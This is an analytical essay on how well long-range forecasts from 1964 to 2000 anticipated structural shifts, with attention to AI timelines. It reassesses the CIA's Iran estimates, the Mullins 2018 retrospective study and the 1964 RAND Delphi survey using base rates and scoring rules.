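# How often long-range forecasts missed structural shifts, and what that means for AI timelines

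## What counts as a missed structural shift, and how a forecast is scored

Long-range forecasts describe the world ten or more years ahead. Governments, armed forces and think tanks have made them in an organised way since the mid-twentieth century, covering populations, oil supplies, weapons, regimes and machines. Many of the forecast dates have now passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

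In August 1978 American intelligence analysts drafted an estimate titled "Iran: Continuity Through 1985". A reviewer noted in the CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran, in Senior Review Panel Report on Intelligence Judgments* (1984) that they avoided serious speculation about any alternative to the Shah's regime. The Shah fled in January 1979, and the CIA formally dropped the draft on 1 February.

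A structural shift is a lasting change in how a system behaves, after which earlier trends and assumptions no longer hold. The fall of the Shah was one. Analysts had assumed that he was a strong monarch who would use force if things became serious, and that the opposition would split. Neither assumption helped anyone think about the Islamic Republic. A recession that reverses after two years is not a structural shift, however badly forecasters miss it. But nobody can tell on the day whether a change will last. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, US officials believed for months after the Shah left that they could come to terms with the new regime or that it would soon collapse.

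Interest in the record of old forecasts now comes largely from people trying to forecast another shift, transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Careful forecasters give an AI timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives, rather than a single year. For instance, they might give 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and some chance of never. People disagree about these timelines partly because of computing power and test results, and partly because of how they think forecasting should be done, especially how much it should count against a claim that it sounds like science fiction.

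### Five outcomes

A development counts as dismissed if a forecaster named it and rated it very unlikely, impossible or far off, and as omitted if the forecast never mentioned it. The following table shows each combination of what the forecaster did and what happened.

| What the forecaster did | What happened in the period | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated it likely | It happened | Hit | Lee de Forest, 1913: radio will carry speech across the Atlantic |
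| Rated it likely | It did not happen | False alarm | British Telecom, 2005: extinct species will be back by 2010 |
| Dismissed it | It happened | Dismissed-but-realized | CIA, August 1978: Iran is not close to revolution |
| Dismissed it | It did not happen | Correct dismissal | Most climate scientists, 1970s: no new ice age is coming |
| Never mentioned it | It happened | Omission | Postwar futurists: women's mass entry into paid work |

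There is no row for things that nobody mentioned and that did not happen, since the list of those has no end.

Each row records one forecast, so one event can appear in several rows. De Forest's forecast was a hit, since engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris in 1915. But his accusers had called his statements absurd and charged him with fraud for selling stock based on the forecast. *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) tells the story because they used the word "absurd."

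The forecasts about Iran fall into even more rows. In *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*, Kevjn Lim quotes the CIA's August 1978 judgment that the country was "not in a revolutionary or even 'prerevolutionary' situation", which is a plain dismissal. The draft estimate is closer to an omission. The reviewer found a little speculation about the Shah's end in the estimates, but only about what would follow if he died or was assassinated. A paper the State Department drafted in September belongs in neither row. Its drafters thought the Shah seemed out of immediate danger, but they had considerable doubt that he could last another 18 to 24 months.

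*What we got wrong*, by the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the European Union's foreign policy think tank, collects several dozen failed predictions, including the British Telecom timeline. Some of them failed because people acted on the warning. Technicians fixed the date fault that threatened to crash computers on 1 January 2000, and governments banned the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. Such a forecast counts as a false alarm, in the same row as the revived species, although it may have been sound when somebody made it.

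One of the EUISS cases fits two rows in turn, because forecasters first omitted a shift and then overshot once they saw it. EUISS claims that no futurist anticipated women's move into the labour force. In 1983, with the move well under way, an article on the future of marriage projected that at the 1960 to 1980 pace, the participation rate of American married women aged 25 to 44 would match married men's 97.1% in only fifteen years. The rate levelled off at about 60% in the early 1990s.

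### The dismissed share and the base rate

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Luke Muehlhauser complained that people tend to pick examples that suit their view of long-range forecasting, either forecasts that look prescient or blunders. Even without this bias, a list of blunders can only show the share of actual shifts that forecasters had dismissed. To judge a dismissal made today, we need the share of dismissed developments that later happened.

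Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose that in 1975 a panel goes through 200 possible developments and rates 20 of them likely by 2000 and 180 very unlikely. By 2000, 4 of the 20 have happened and 9 of the 180, plus 2 that the panel never thought of. That makes 15 shifts, of which the panel had dismissed 9. The dismissed share is 9/15, or 60%, and a journalist could write a very funny article about the panel. But only 9 of its 180 dismissals went wrong. That 5% is the base rate, meaning how often something happens in a defined class of comparable cases. A line of arithmetic connects the two figures:

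dismissed share = base rate × (number dismissed ÷ number of shifts) = 0.05 × (180 ÷ 15) = 0.60

The dismissed share is high because the panel dismissed nine tenths of the developments it considered. Its ratings were still informative, since one in five of the developments it called likely happened, four times the rate among those it dismissed. Whether the panel misjudged the 180 it dismissed depends on what it meant by "very unlikely". If it meant 5%, the nine that happened are exactly what it should have expected, but if it meant 1%, it should have expected about two.

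The base rate also has a weakness, because it depends on who drew up the list. If the panel adds 1,000 silly ideas, none of which happens, the base rate falls from 5% to under 1% (9 of 1,180), while the dismissed share stays at 60%. So a base rate means little without its reference class, the set of past cases it was taken from. Developments that competent people were seriously arguing for at the time presumably have a higher base rate than all the developments anyone ever dismissed. This is also a reason to prefer forecasts scored line by line from whole documents, such as a sample of 423 from sixteen reports of 1964 to 2000, to any anthology of famous errors.

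The CIA's internal review of its failure on Iran, *Analysis of NFAC's Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, Mid-1977* (1979), found that in more than a year of unrest the agency's analysts had not produced one paper mainly about whether the regime could fall. It recommended that analysts routinely set out alternatives. But it did not base the case for this on Iran because, it acknowledged, the prevailing view is usually right, or less wrong than many of its rivals.

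### Calibration and the Brier score

If forecasters give numerical probabilities, readers don't have to guess what "very unlikely" meant. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events a 10% chance, about five of them should happen.

The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. Averaged over many forecasts, the score is a fair measure of a forecaster. A person who answers 50% to everything gets exactly 0.25, regardless of the outcomes.

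The Brier score also gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The slope of that expression in q is 2(q − p), which is zero only where q equals p, so reporting p gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Muehlhauser notes that some studies lacked one even though their designers planned to check accuracy.

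For rare and dramatic events, the Brier score penalizes extreme overconfidence too lightly. Suppose that a dismissed development happens. A forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.98 and one who gave it one in a million scores 1.00, although their probabilities differ by a factor of ten thousand. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, separates them much more, at 4.6 and 13.8, again with lower being better. The choice between the two rules affects the most quoted claim about dismissed futures.

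### Absurdity bias and status quo bias

Yudkowsky describes an absurdity heuristic, a habit of rating a claim as less probable the further it departs from what is typical. It works most of the time, since most objects do not fall upward. It becomes absurdity bias when people rate a claim as less likely than the evidence warrants because it sounds strange. Yudkowsky thinks this happens when they know something that should override the first impression, as with a helium balloon, which known physical laws show must rise. It also happens when surface patterns are not stable over the period in question, which he argues is the normal condition of the future over fifty years. He concludes that over the last few centuries, people who dismissed claims as absurd would have done better to spread their probability evenly, in effect saying "I don't know".

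Commenters on the post immediately disputed this. One pointed out that the strange things that came true are a highly self-selected sample, and recalled a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which had turned out about right. Yudkowsky's evidence is about the dismissed share, but his conclusion depends on the base rate.

As a rough test, suppose the invented panel puts 1% on each of its 180 dismissed developments and 9 happen. Its average Brier score is about 0.05, far better than the 0.25 of someone who says 50% to them all. Its total logarithmic score is also better, at 43 against 125, where lower is better. The panel does worse on the logarithmic score only if it puts its dismissals at about one in a million or lower. On these numbers, Yudkowsky is wrong about people who use "absurd" to mean "I would be surprised", but right about people who use it to mean that the matter needs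 no further thought. He says the heuristic ruled out the real outcomes as too absurd to consider, which suggests that he had the second group in mind.

Calling something absurd can hurt a forecaster's score even in the word's milder sense. Another reader supposed that it means a 1% chance and that such calls are right nine times in ten. Compared with someone who said 10% each time, this forecaster gave a tenth of the probability to the one event that happened. The nine correct calls make up only a factor of about 2.4 in total (0.99/0.9, nine times over), so the forecaster ends up behind by a factor of about four and is badly overconfident despite being right 90% of the time.

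Status quo bias is a different error from absurdity bias, although the two often push forecasts the same way. EUISS describes it as thinking about the future from the standpoint of today, so that people overrate current issues and extend current trends. This can also lead them to predict dramatic change. Around the Arab Spring of 2011, several forecasters expected China to democratise because they treated that year's unrest as a long-term trend. EUISS counts this as status quo bias too. The bias can therefore produce false alarms when the present is in upheaval, while absurdity bias mostly produces misses.

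Knowing about these errors does little to prevent them. In the same paper, written around 2019, EUISS declared that translation "will always require input from a human translator", arguing that computers lack humour, context and creativity. People now read unedited machine translations every day. Expertise is not a reliable defence either, according to a CIA instructor who taught analysts about the agency's record. The course syllabus, in the CIA's *Intelligence Successes and Failures* (1984), lists a "paradox of expertise": the person who knows a country's nuances best is handicapped in anticipating sharp changes there.

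### Why old forecasts resist scoring

Muehlhauser tried to measure the accuracy of a large number of old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, but found it difficult to learn much of value. The first problem is that some forecasts are worded too vaguely to score clearly. A 1980 forecast had world population rising by 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was a little over 6.1 billion, so scoring the forecast only requires deciding how close counts as right. A 1964 forecast had automation advancing by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, so the forecast came true if chess is enough, but was a false alarm on a stricter reading.

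Even a precisely worded forecast may lack the data needed to score it. In 1967, a forecaster predicted that there would be about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers who later tried to score this forecast found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Agencies change what they measure, so a data series is more likely to have changed or been discontinued over a longer forecast horizon.

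Most old forecasts don't state probabilities, and this is probably the worst gap in the evidence on whether forecasters dismissed a development. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a poor result if they were 90% sure of each, but perfect calibration if they were 50% sure. Old forecasters wrote "possibly" or "likely", which mean very different odds to different people, or gave no indication of their confidence. In late November 1978, American intelligence agencies finally considered that the Shah might fall. They thought a military regime was a likely successor and a radical government based on the religious opposition was "less likely". If that meant 30%, the forecast was an ordinary miss, but if it meant 3%, the agencies had dismissed the possibility.

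A score also has to account for how hard the questions were. A forecaster can build a good record by predicting easy things, and can look well calibrated by giving 50% to every toss of a fair coin. To correct for this, the forecaster can be compared with a baseline, a simple method applied to the same questions. The baseline could be trend extrapolation, which continues a measured past trend, or a no-change forecast, which assumes things will stay as they are. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran long forecasting studies with political experts, built a baseline into his questions. He offered fixed answers that covered every possibility, such as whether a state's borders would remain the same, expand or contract, so a random guesser would be right a third of the time. Muehlhauser found that the older long-range exercises rarely allow such a comparison.

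He also doubts that the forecasters were trying very hard to be accurate, or at least that anyone gave them a reason to. Many exercises seem to have had no plan to check the forecasts later, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies, or with their funders, ever did. He commissioned a new retrospective study from researchers whose earlier work had been unusually open about its methods, but found its results hard to learn from too, partly for the same reasons.

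Dismissed developments are also hard to count, for a reason not on Muehlhauser's list. Forecasters publish what they expect, but they only occasionally write down what they reject, usually because someone else has been promoting it. Most of what a panel dismisses in a meeting goes unrecorded. Any count of dismissals is therefore drawn from the developments that somebody found worth arguing against, and those were probably more likely to happen than the rest.

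## Sixteen reports from 1964 to 2000 scored against events

A partial way around this problem is to check every forecast in whole reports, as the study that Muehlhauser commissioned did (Mullins 2018, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*). The researchers worked for Bryce Space and Technology, a consultancy near Washington that had earlier scored 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Their study is fairly informative about how often things happened when serious forecasters said they would, but much less so about things forecasters dismissed, mainly because of how the researchers put the sample together.

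### From 769 forecasts to 423

Muehlhauser chose seventeen documents after quickly skimming each. He wanted authors who were trying to say which events were more likely, had put real effort in, and wrote for a demanding audience such as a government agency. The forecasts also had to describe a world somewhat different from the authors' own, so he did not want predictions such as "vacuum cleaners will continue to exist". The sample is therefore of careful work and leans heavily towards forecasts of change.

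Mullins dropped one of the seventeen, a 1987 United Nations report on sustainable development, because it only cited other people's forecasts. Ten of the remaining sixteen came from governments or intergovernmental bodies. They include UN projections of urban population, two NASA surveys of space technology, the *Global 2000* report to President Carter, the first assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence report *Global Trends 2015*. Five came from research and industry organisations, among them a 1964 expert survey by the RAND Corporation and *The Limits to Growth*. The sixteenth was the Hudson Institute's 1967 book *The Year 2000*.

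The team extracted 769 forecasts and excluded eight that used words like "perhaps" or made claims about causes. Each of the other 761 had a date at least ten years ahead that had since passed, an identifiable method, and wording specific enough to test. The team then looked for evidence of what had happened, normally from two independent sources, and determined the outcomes of 435 forecasts. Mullins removed 12 of these as outliers because they had missed their date by more than 23 years, which left 423 for the statistics.

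Most of the old reports gave no probabilities, so the team wrote a lexicon to interpret their wording. It took "will", "should" and "likely" to mean a probability above 60%, and counted those statements as forecasts that the event would occur. It took "may" and "could" to mean 40 to 60%, and did not count those statements as forecasts. It took "improbable" to mean that the event would not happen. This is workable, but it treats a forecaster who was nearly certain the same as one who was leaning slightly.

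### On time, at the wrong time, or not at all

A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. In 1975 NASA forecast that by 2000 at least one link between satellites in the US space program would be optical. Since 30% of that 25-year forecast is 7.5 years, the event had to happen between mid-1992 and mid-2007, which the database rounds to 1992 and 2008. The researchers dated the first such link to 2007 and scored the forecast a success. If a report gave a range of dates, the event had to happen within that range.

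Whether the same forecast came true depends on how it is read. The 2007 link connected a German commercial radar satellite with an American missile-defence satellite. According to one researcher's note in the database, counting this as a success assumes that the "U.S. space program" means more than NASA and that only one of the two satellites had to be American. On a stricter reading, the forecast had not come true. Mullins rated 41% of the 435 cases as needing a moderate amount or a lot of interpretation.

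Of the 423 forecasts, 152 (36%) succeeded. Another 84 events happened, but outside the forecast window. Mullins does not give that number, but another table lists 236 forecasts with a measurable timing error, meaning that the event happened at some date, and subtracting the 152 successes leaves 84. The other 187 forecasts had not come true when the team last checked, usually in 2015 or later.

| Method | Analysed | On time | Outside the window | Not realized | On-time rate |
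|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 38 | 14 | 26 | 49% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 42% |
| Models | 108 | 41 | 22 | 45 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 40 | 24 | 64 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 10 | 9 | 39 | 17% |
| Analysis of other sources | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 13% |
| Several methods combined | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 423 | 152 | 84 | 187 | 36% |

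The models row has one more failure than Mullins's own table of methods, which adds up to only 422.

Appendix C of the study gives the same split to within a few forecasts. It lists the twelve outliers, all of them events that happened at the wrong time. Including them gives 96 of 435 forecasts outside the window and leaves the number that did not happen at 187. The appendix also has 147 successes where the main tables have 152, because it counts one fewer for expert opinion, three fewer for scenarios and one fewer for models. With 147 successes, the 423 forecasts that exclude the outliers divide into 147 on time, 89 at the wrong time and 187 that did not happen. With either count, roughly 35% were on time, a fifth came at the wrong time and 44% did not happen.

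The 187 include plain false alarms, forecasts that got the direction wrong, and near misses that few readers would call false alarms. NASA forecast in 1975 that by 2000 large crews in space could live on fully recycled air, water and food, which was still out of reach in 2018. In 1980, the *Global 2000* report projected that world food production would rise 90% between 1970 and 2000 and that the real price of food would rise 95%. Production was up 91% by 1999, but the price had fallen by more than half, so anyone who planned for expensive food would have done badly even though the production forecast was nearly exact. The same report expected 92% of population growth to occur in less developed countries. The true share was about 90%, so the forecast was counted as unrealized.

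Even so, the forecasters look overconfident. If "will" and "likely" meant a probability above 60%, as in the lexicon, then more than 60% of these forecasts should have come true, but only 36% did so on time and 56% at any date. Leaving out the scenario forecasts, which may describe a possible future that the writer doesn't think likely, only raises the figures to 38% and 58%. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a separate panel also judged fewer than half of a hundred forecasts from the Hudson book good and timely.

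### Trend lines and experts

Forecasts based on quantitative trend analysis were on time about three times as often as those based on expert opinion, a difference that would arise by chance about once in ten thousand times (p = 0.0001). They also clearly outperformed scenarios (p = 0.009), but their lead over models could be luck (p = 0.10). Qualitative trend analysis also outperformed expert opinion.

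But comparing methods in this sample often amounts to comparing individual reports. All but one of the expert forecasts came from the RAND survey, and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from one of the NASA documents. Quantitative trend analysis covers three reports, with success rates of 68% for NASA's other survey, 43% for the UN's urban projections and 20% for a UN report on farming. So the spread within the best method is wider than the gap between it and expert opinion. The reports also tackled different questions over different spans. The UN's demographers were extending a curve, while the RAND panel was guessing at inventions, some of them so far off that a cut-off at 35 years would have removed 24% of the expert forecasts, all of them failures.

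An earlier paper from the same group, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), covered only technology and also found quantitative methods the most accurate. But it reported that expert methods produced the most forecasts that came true at some point, and concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. In the 2018 figures, by contrast, only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts came true at any date, the lowest share of any method. Those 58 forecasts come essentially from one 1964 survey, so they don't refute the 2013 conclusion, but they make it hard to rely on.

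Success rates were similar across subjects, except for economics. They were 41% for population and the workforce, 40% for natural resources, 37% for technology, 31% for energy and about 30% for the environment. Only 17 of 91 economic forecasts (19%) succeeded. Just over half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, so it is unclear whether the economy is harder to forecast or the methods used were weaker. Mullins also tried to predict a forecast's accuracy from its attributes and failed, but a statistical model had to explain 80% of the variation to count as a success, which is a very high bar.

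Success rates for individual reports varied even more, but they rest on very few forecasts. *Agriculture 2000*, written in 1983 by the research institute Battelle, scored seven out of seven. *Global Trends 2015* contributed a single forecast, which failed. The study gives the IPCC's success rate as 6.7%, but this is an arithmetic error, as four successes out of fifteen is 27%.

### Where the 21% comes from

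To judge whether 36% is good, Mullins compared it with a random guess, which would supposedly succeed 21% of the time. The calculation starts with a forecast of length t years. The window for success is 30% of t on each side, plus the target year itself, so it is 1 + 0.6t years wide. A ten-year forecast has a window of 7 years. Mullins then assumed that the event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, the sum of the longest forecast in the sample (36 years) and the largest timing error left after removing the outliers (23 years). So the chance of success is

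chance = (1 + 0.6t) ÷ 59

or 12% for a ten-year forecast and 38% for a 36-year one. Averaging over every length from 1 to 36 years gives 12.1 ÷ 59, or about 21%.

The averaging includes forecast lengths that are not in the study, which covers only forecasts of ten years or more. Averaging from 10 to 36 years gives a guess rate of 25%. Appendix C seems to use that figure without acknowledging it, because it reports a p-value of 0.37 for the method with one success in eight, which is correct for a guess rate of 25%. A guess rate of 21% gives 0.47, as in the main text. The 59-year range is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on which outliers Mullins removed. The largest error in the full set was 42 years, and keeping it would widen the range to 78 years and cut the guess rate to about 16%.

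These choices affect the study's first headline finding, that every method beats an uninformed guess. The statistical test could not show this, because it assumed that a method is at least as good as guessing and checked only whether the data contradicted that assumption. Mullins took the lack of a contradiction as showing that every method does better. But two methods, expert opinion and the analysis of other sources, scored below the 21% guess rate, and the test found only that this could be due to chance. With the appendix's counts and its apparent guess rate of 25%, expert opinion is significantly worse than guessing (p = 0.04). Trend analysis and models beat guessing at either rate. Scenarios comfortably beat 21% but are not clearly better than 25%.

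Muehlhauser does not find the random-guess baseline convincing. One reason is that some of the forecasts, such as the statement that world population in 2000 would be under seven billion, are not about timing, so they can't be compared with a random date. More generally, a random guess is a weak baseline, because someone forecasting a city's population in 2000 would extend the trend of the last few decades. The study doesn't compare the forecasts with trend extrapolation or a no-change forecast, either of which would have been much harder to beat, so we don't know whether the official projections in the sample did better than a simple extrapolation.

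### Why the horizon seemed not to matter

Mullins found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years, eleven to twenty years and more than twenty years. This is less encouraging for thirty-year forecasts than it seems, because the 30% rule gives longer forecasts wider windows. A ten-year forecast can be three years out and still count as correct, while a thirty-year forecast can be nine years out. The last column of this table applies Mullins's guessing formula to each band separately, with forecast lengths spread evenly up to 36 years.

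| Length of forecast | Analysed | On time | On-time rate | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 16 | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 124 | 42 | 34% | 17% |
| Over 20 years | 252 | 94 | 37% | 31% |

The forecasters' lead over guessing falls from 22 points to 6. So the study shows only that errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast, not that accuracy holds up over time. A table in the appendix fits this, with an average timing error about three years smaller for the shortest forecasts than for the longest, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Fye and colleagues also found that shorter-range technology forecasts were more accurate, and *Long range subjective probability* (2016), on geopolitical forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, starts from the view that predictability tends to decline with time, at varying rates.

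### Early as often as late

For each event that happened, Mullins subtracted the forecast date from the actual date, so a negative error means the event came earlier than forecast. The errors were spread about evenly around zero, and Mullins concluded that long-range forecasts are as likely to place events too late as too early. Fye and colleagues had found the same for technology. The median error was zero for scenarios, models and qualitative trends. On average, all 236 events came about one year early, and the typical miss in either direction was about six years. Only the expert forecasts had a strong bias, with events coming about six years early on average.

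Part of this balance comes from how the team read the forecasts. Muehlhauser points out that they treated each one as saying that something would *first* happen around a given year. In 1975, NASA wrote that its deep-space network in 1985 would consist of certain antennas in California, Spain and Australia. The antennas were already there in 1972, so the team scored a correct description of 1985 as a failure, with the event thirteen years early. NASA's forecast that simple commercial robots would be introduced in the 1990s is fairer to score this way, because it did describe a first occurrence. But General Motors had installed robots in 1961, so the database records the event as 34 years early. It seems odd to call that pessimism about the future, since the event came fourteen years before the forecast was written. Of the twelve outliers, nine were early and three late, and five of the nine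 early events happened before their forecasts were written. The largest error, 42 years, belongs to a 1964 forecast for 1984 whose event the team dated to 1942, apparently because the bazooka already met the description.

Late events are undercounted for a different reason. An event that has not happened has no timing error, so a forecast for 2000 that was still unfulfilled in 2018 dropped out of the calculation despite being at least eighteen years late. Not all of the 187 forecasts in this position were just late, but including them would shift the result a long way towards forecasts expecting events too soon. Many forecasts that had nothing to do with timing also received an error of zero, so some of the zeros are not really measurements. The finding therefore probably shows only that, among forecasts that came true, there is no strong sign of a lean towards too early or too late.

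Timing errors can be measured only for events that were forecast and then happened, so they cannot show that forecasters miss surprises about as often as they predict ones that never happen. A set of reports could have perfectly balanced timing errors and still have left out every important change of the period.

### The unchecked forecasts and the missing dismissals

The team left 326 of the 761 assessable forecasts (43%) unverified, which Mullins attributes to a lack of time and adequate information. If all 326 had failed, the success rate would be 20%, and if all had succeeded, it would be 63%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much bias in which forecasts were verified could matter. Forecasts that are easy to check against official statistics tend to concern slow-moving quantities such as population. Battelle's farming report has a perfect score, but the team verified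 only seven of the 38 usable forecasts that the study's list of sources attributes to it.

Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study and suggests it may be more useful as a collection of forecasts for others to judge by other methods. His caution seems right for the comparisons between forecasting methods and time horizons. The share of forecasts that came true looks more reliable because it doesn't depend on the 30% rule or the random guess, though it covers only the 57% of forecasts that the team managed to check.

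The data contain almost no negative forecasts, meaning forecasts that something will not happen by a certain time. Appendix C states that there are none, but one of the 435, from a 1977 energy study, was that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. That was correct, and the team scored it as a success with no timing error. Battelle's report also forecast that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for a significant number of farms by 2000, but Muehlhauser lists this among the forecasts too vague to judge. These cases are too few to produce a base rate for dismissed developments.

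The study also cannot count omissions, although the data contain traces of them. At least eight of the forecasts concern places that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. Mullins treats these as a problem of interpretation, because the researchers had to work out what to measure instead, and remarks that the forecasters "could not have anticipated that these terms and regions would become obsolete". Forecasters lost no points for failing to foresee either country's break-up, because the study scored only the forecasts they made.

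## Two technology lists from the 1960s: RAND and the Hudson Institute

Two of the sixteen sources do record what their makers thought unlikely. In 1964 the RAND Corporation asked its experts when various technologies would arrive and let them answer "never". In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute sorted 135 possible innovations into three tables, from very likely to barely credible. Both lists include thinking machines.

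### The Delphi method

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer tried to forecast the next ten to fifty years in six areas, each with its own panel: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants.

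They wanted expert judgment without a committee. In a meeting, a good speaker or a visible majority can sway the others, and people dislike retreating from an opinion they have voiced in public. The Delphi method, which RAND researchers had already tried out, keeps the experts apart. They answer questionnaires separately, receive a summary of the group's answers without names, and answer again. The science panel's four rounds, about two months apart, went like this:

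1. The organisers asked for inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and boiled the replies down to 49 items.
2. Each expert spread 100% of probability over a series of periods for each item. From this the organisers worked out the year by which that expert gave the item an even chance. They then took the median of these years across the panel, and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers.
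3. The organisers announced a consensus on ten items and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to explain. They picked 17 of the other 39 for further work, reworded some of them, and asked people with unusually early or late dates for their reasons.
4. They sent round the majority view together with the minority's reasons, and asked for dates once more.

One item on the RAND list was the widespread use of drugs to change personality. Its median date was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer had made the wording more precise between rounds and the panel's membership had changed, so they were unsure why the median moved. Still, a forecast that moves by 67 years within a few months cannot have had a firm basis.

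Across all the repeated questions, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five eighths of its initial width. This shows that the experts came to agree, but not that they were right. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977), a later defence of such work, proposes a better test, which is whether a forecast helps people separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. The final range for controlled fusion power was 1980 to 2000, and it has still not arrived, so the experts had removed some genuine uncertainty.

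Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that would develop gradually. They also addressed the objection that relying on medians works against an expert with a far-out opinion, who may be right about a development the others dismiss. They replied that Delphi gives such an expert the chance to persuade the rest, but conceded that they had not pressed hard enough for the reasons behind minority opinions and had rejected some items early that deserved more exploration.

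### What the panels forecast, and what happened

The dates in this table span the middle half of the experts' answers. Most of the outcomes come from the researchers who worked with Mullins.

| Forecast | Experts' dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, cheap contraception, such as a pill | 1970–1983 | Available by 1963 |
| Automated lookup of legal information | 1971–1988 | 1970 |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1972–1988 | About 1974 |
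| Fully automated rapid transit | 1973–1985 | 1981, in Kobe, Japan |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1971–1996 | Not by 2017; common now |
| Widespread use of household robots | 1980–1996 | Not yet |
| Controlled fusion power | 1980–2000 | Not yet |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1984–2000 | Not by 2000 |
| A military force on the Moon | 1999–never | Not yet |

The scoring was harsh in the first two rows. Mullins counted both forecasts as failures because the events came before the predicted range began. The legal search came only one year early, which few people would consider a bad miss for a forecast made in 1964.

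The row on IQ tests began as a different question. In the first questionnaire on automation, the organisers asked, in effect, when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". They then asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the last round they added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to answer printed questions, perhaps with diagrams. The median became 1995 and then 1990, and "never" disappeared from the middle half of the answers.

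Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of clear wording producing agreement. But the new question was also much narrower, since a machine could pass an IQ test and still be far from the most significant intelligence on earth. By its third round, the science panel had agreed that a machine of that broader kind was decades away, if it ever happened, and the item is missing from the panel's final chart of 31 breakthroughs. The same study therefore contains both an optimistic forecast about machine intelligence and a dismissive one. The dismissive forecast held up for the fifty years the study covered. The optimistic one failed, although language models can now read and answer such test questions, some three decades after the date the panel gave.

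This also clears up the phrase "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which Muehlhauser found so hard to score. It comes from the organisers' summary of the world in 2000, and the question it was based on was much more precise.

The charts list events in order of their median dates, and the order is sometimes as informative as the dates. The automation panel expected the high-IQ machine before electronic newspapers that people could print at home. Newspapers went online in the 1990s. The panel also predicted that office automation would displace a quarter of the workforce by sometime between 1974 and 1979, which did not happen. A third of the panel expected automation to bring social upheaval.

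A few items had "never" as their median. The space panel gave that answer for a military force on the Moon and for a fleet of strategic weapons orbiting the sun. Both forecasts have been right so far, though a quarter of the panel expected the lunar force by 1999. A quarter of the panel also expected control of gravity by 2030, and Gordon and Helmer were surprised that the idea had not been rejected outright. These experts were not especially prone to absurdity bias and, if anything, took strange ideas too seriously.

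Other dismissals don't appear in the charts. The weapons panel suggested 58 systems, and the organisers dropped 26 because a majority thought them infeasible in the foreseeable future, ineffective, or both. Only the other 32 reached the chart. None of the final charts includes a computer that ordinary people would own. Kahn and Wiener did include one three years later. *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's review, mentions home computers among the developments they found probable.

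Only the war panel's forecasts look like modern ones, because they give the probability of an event by a deadline. The panel's median estimate of the chance of another major war was 10% within ten years and 20% within twenty-five (25% in the study's summary). No such war happened, but a single outcome cannot show whether 20% was too high. The panel deserves some credit for stating a number.

### Slow on what came, hopeful about what did not

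Mullins checked 61 of the RAND forecasts and counted 11 successes. That is 18%, although the study's table gives 16.4%, which corresponds to 10 successes. Of the 58 expert forecasts in the trimmed sample, nearly all from RAND, only 19 came true at any date, on average about six years earlier than forecast. The experts therefore seem to have been too cautious about the developments that happened and far too optimistic about the rest.

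Part of this caution comes from the scoring. Mullins's team measured each error from the middle of the date range, but the experts' answers had a long tail of late dates. Gordon and Helmer found that the median lay about a third of the way along the range. For an event twenty years off, the middle of the range is about three years later than the median, so an event that arrived on the median date would score as about three years early. For reliable weather forecasts, the panel's median was 1975 and the team dated the event to 1974, but the database records it as six years early because the middle of the range was 1980.

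As with the bazooka, some of the events had happened before anybody forecast them, including cheap oral contraception (1963) and small tactical nuclear weapons (1961). These two effects account for most of the six years.

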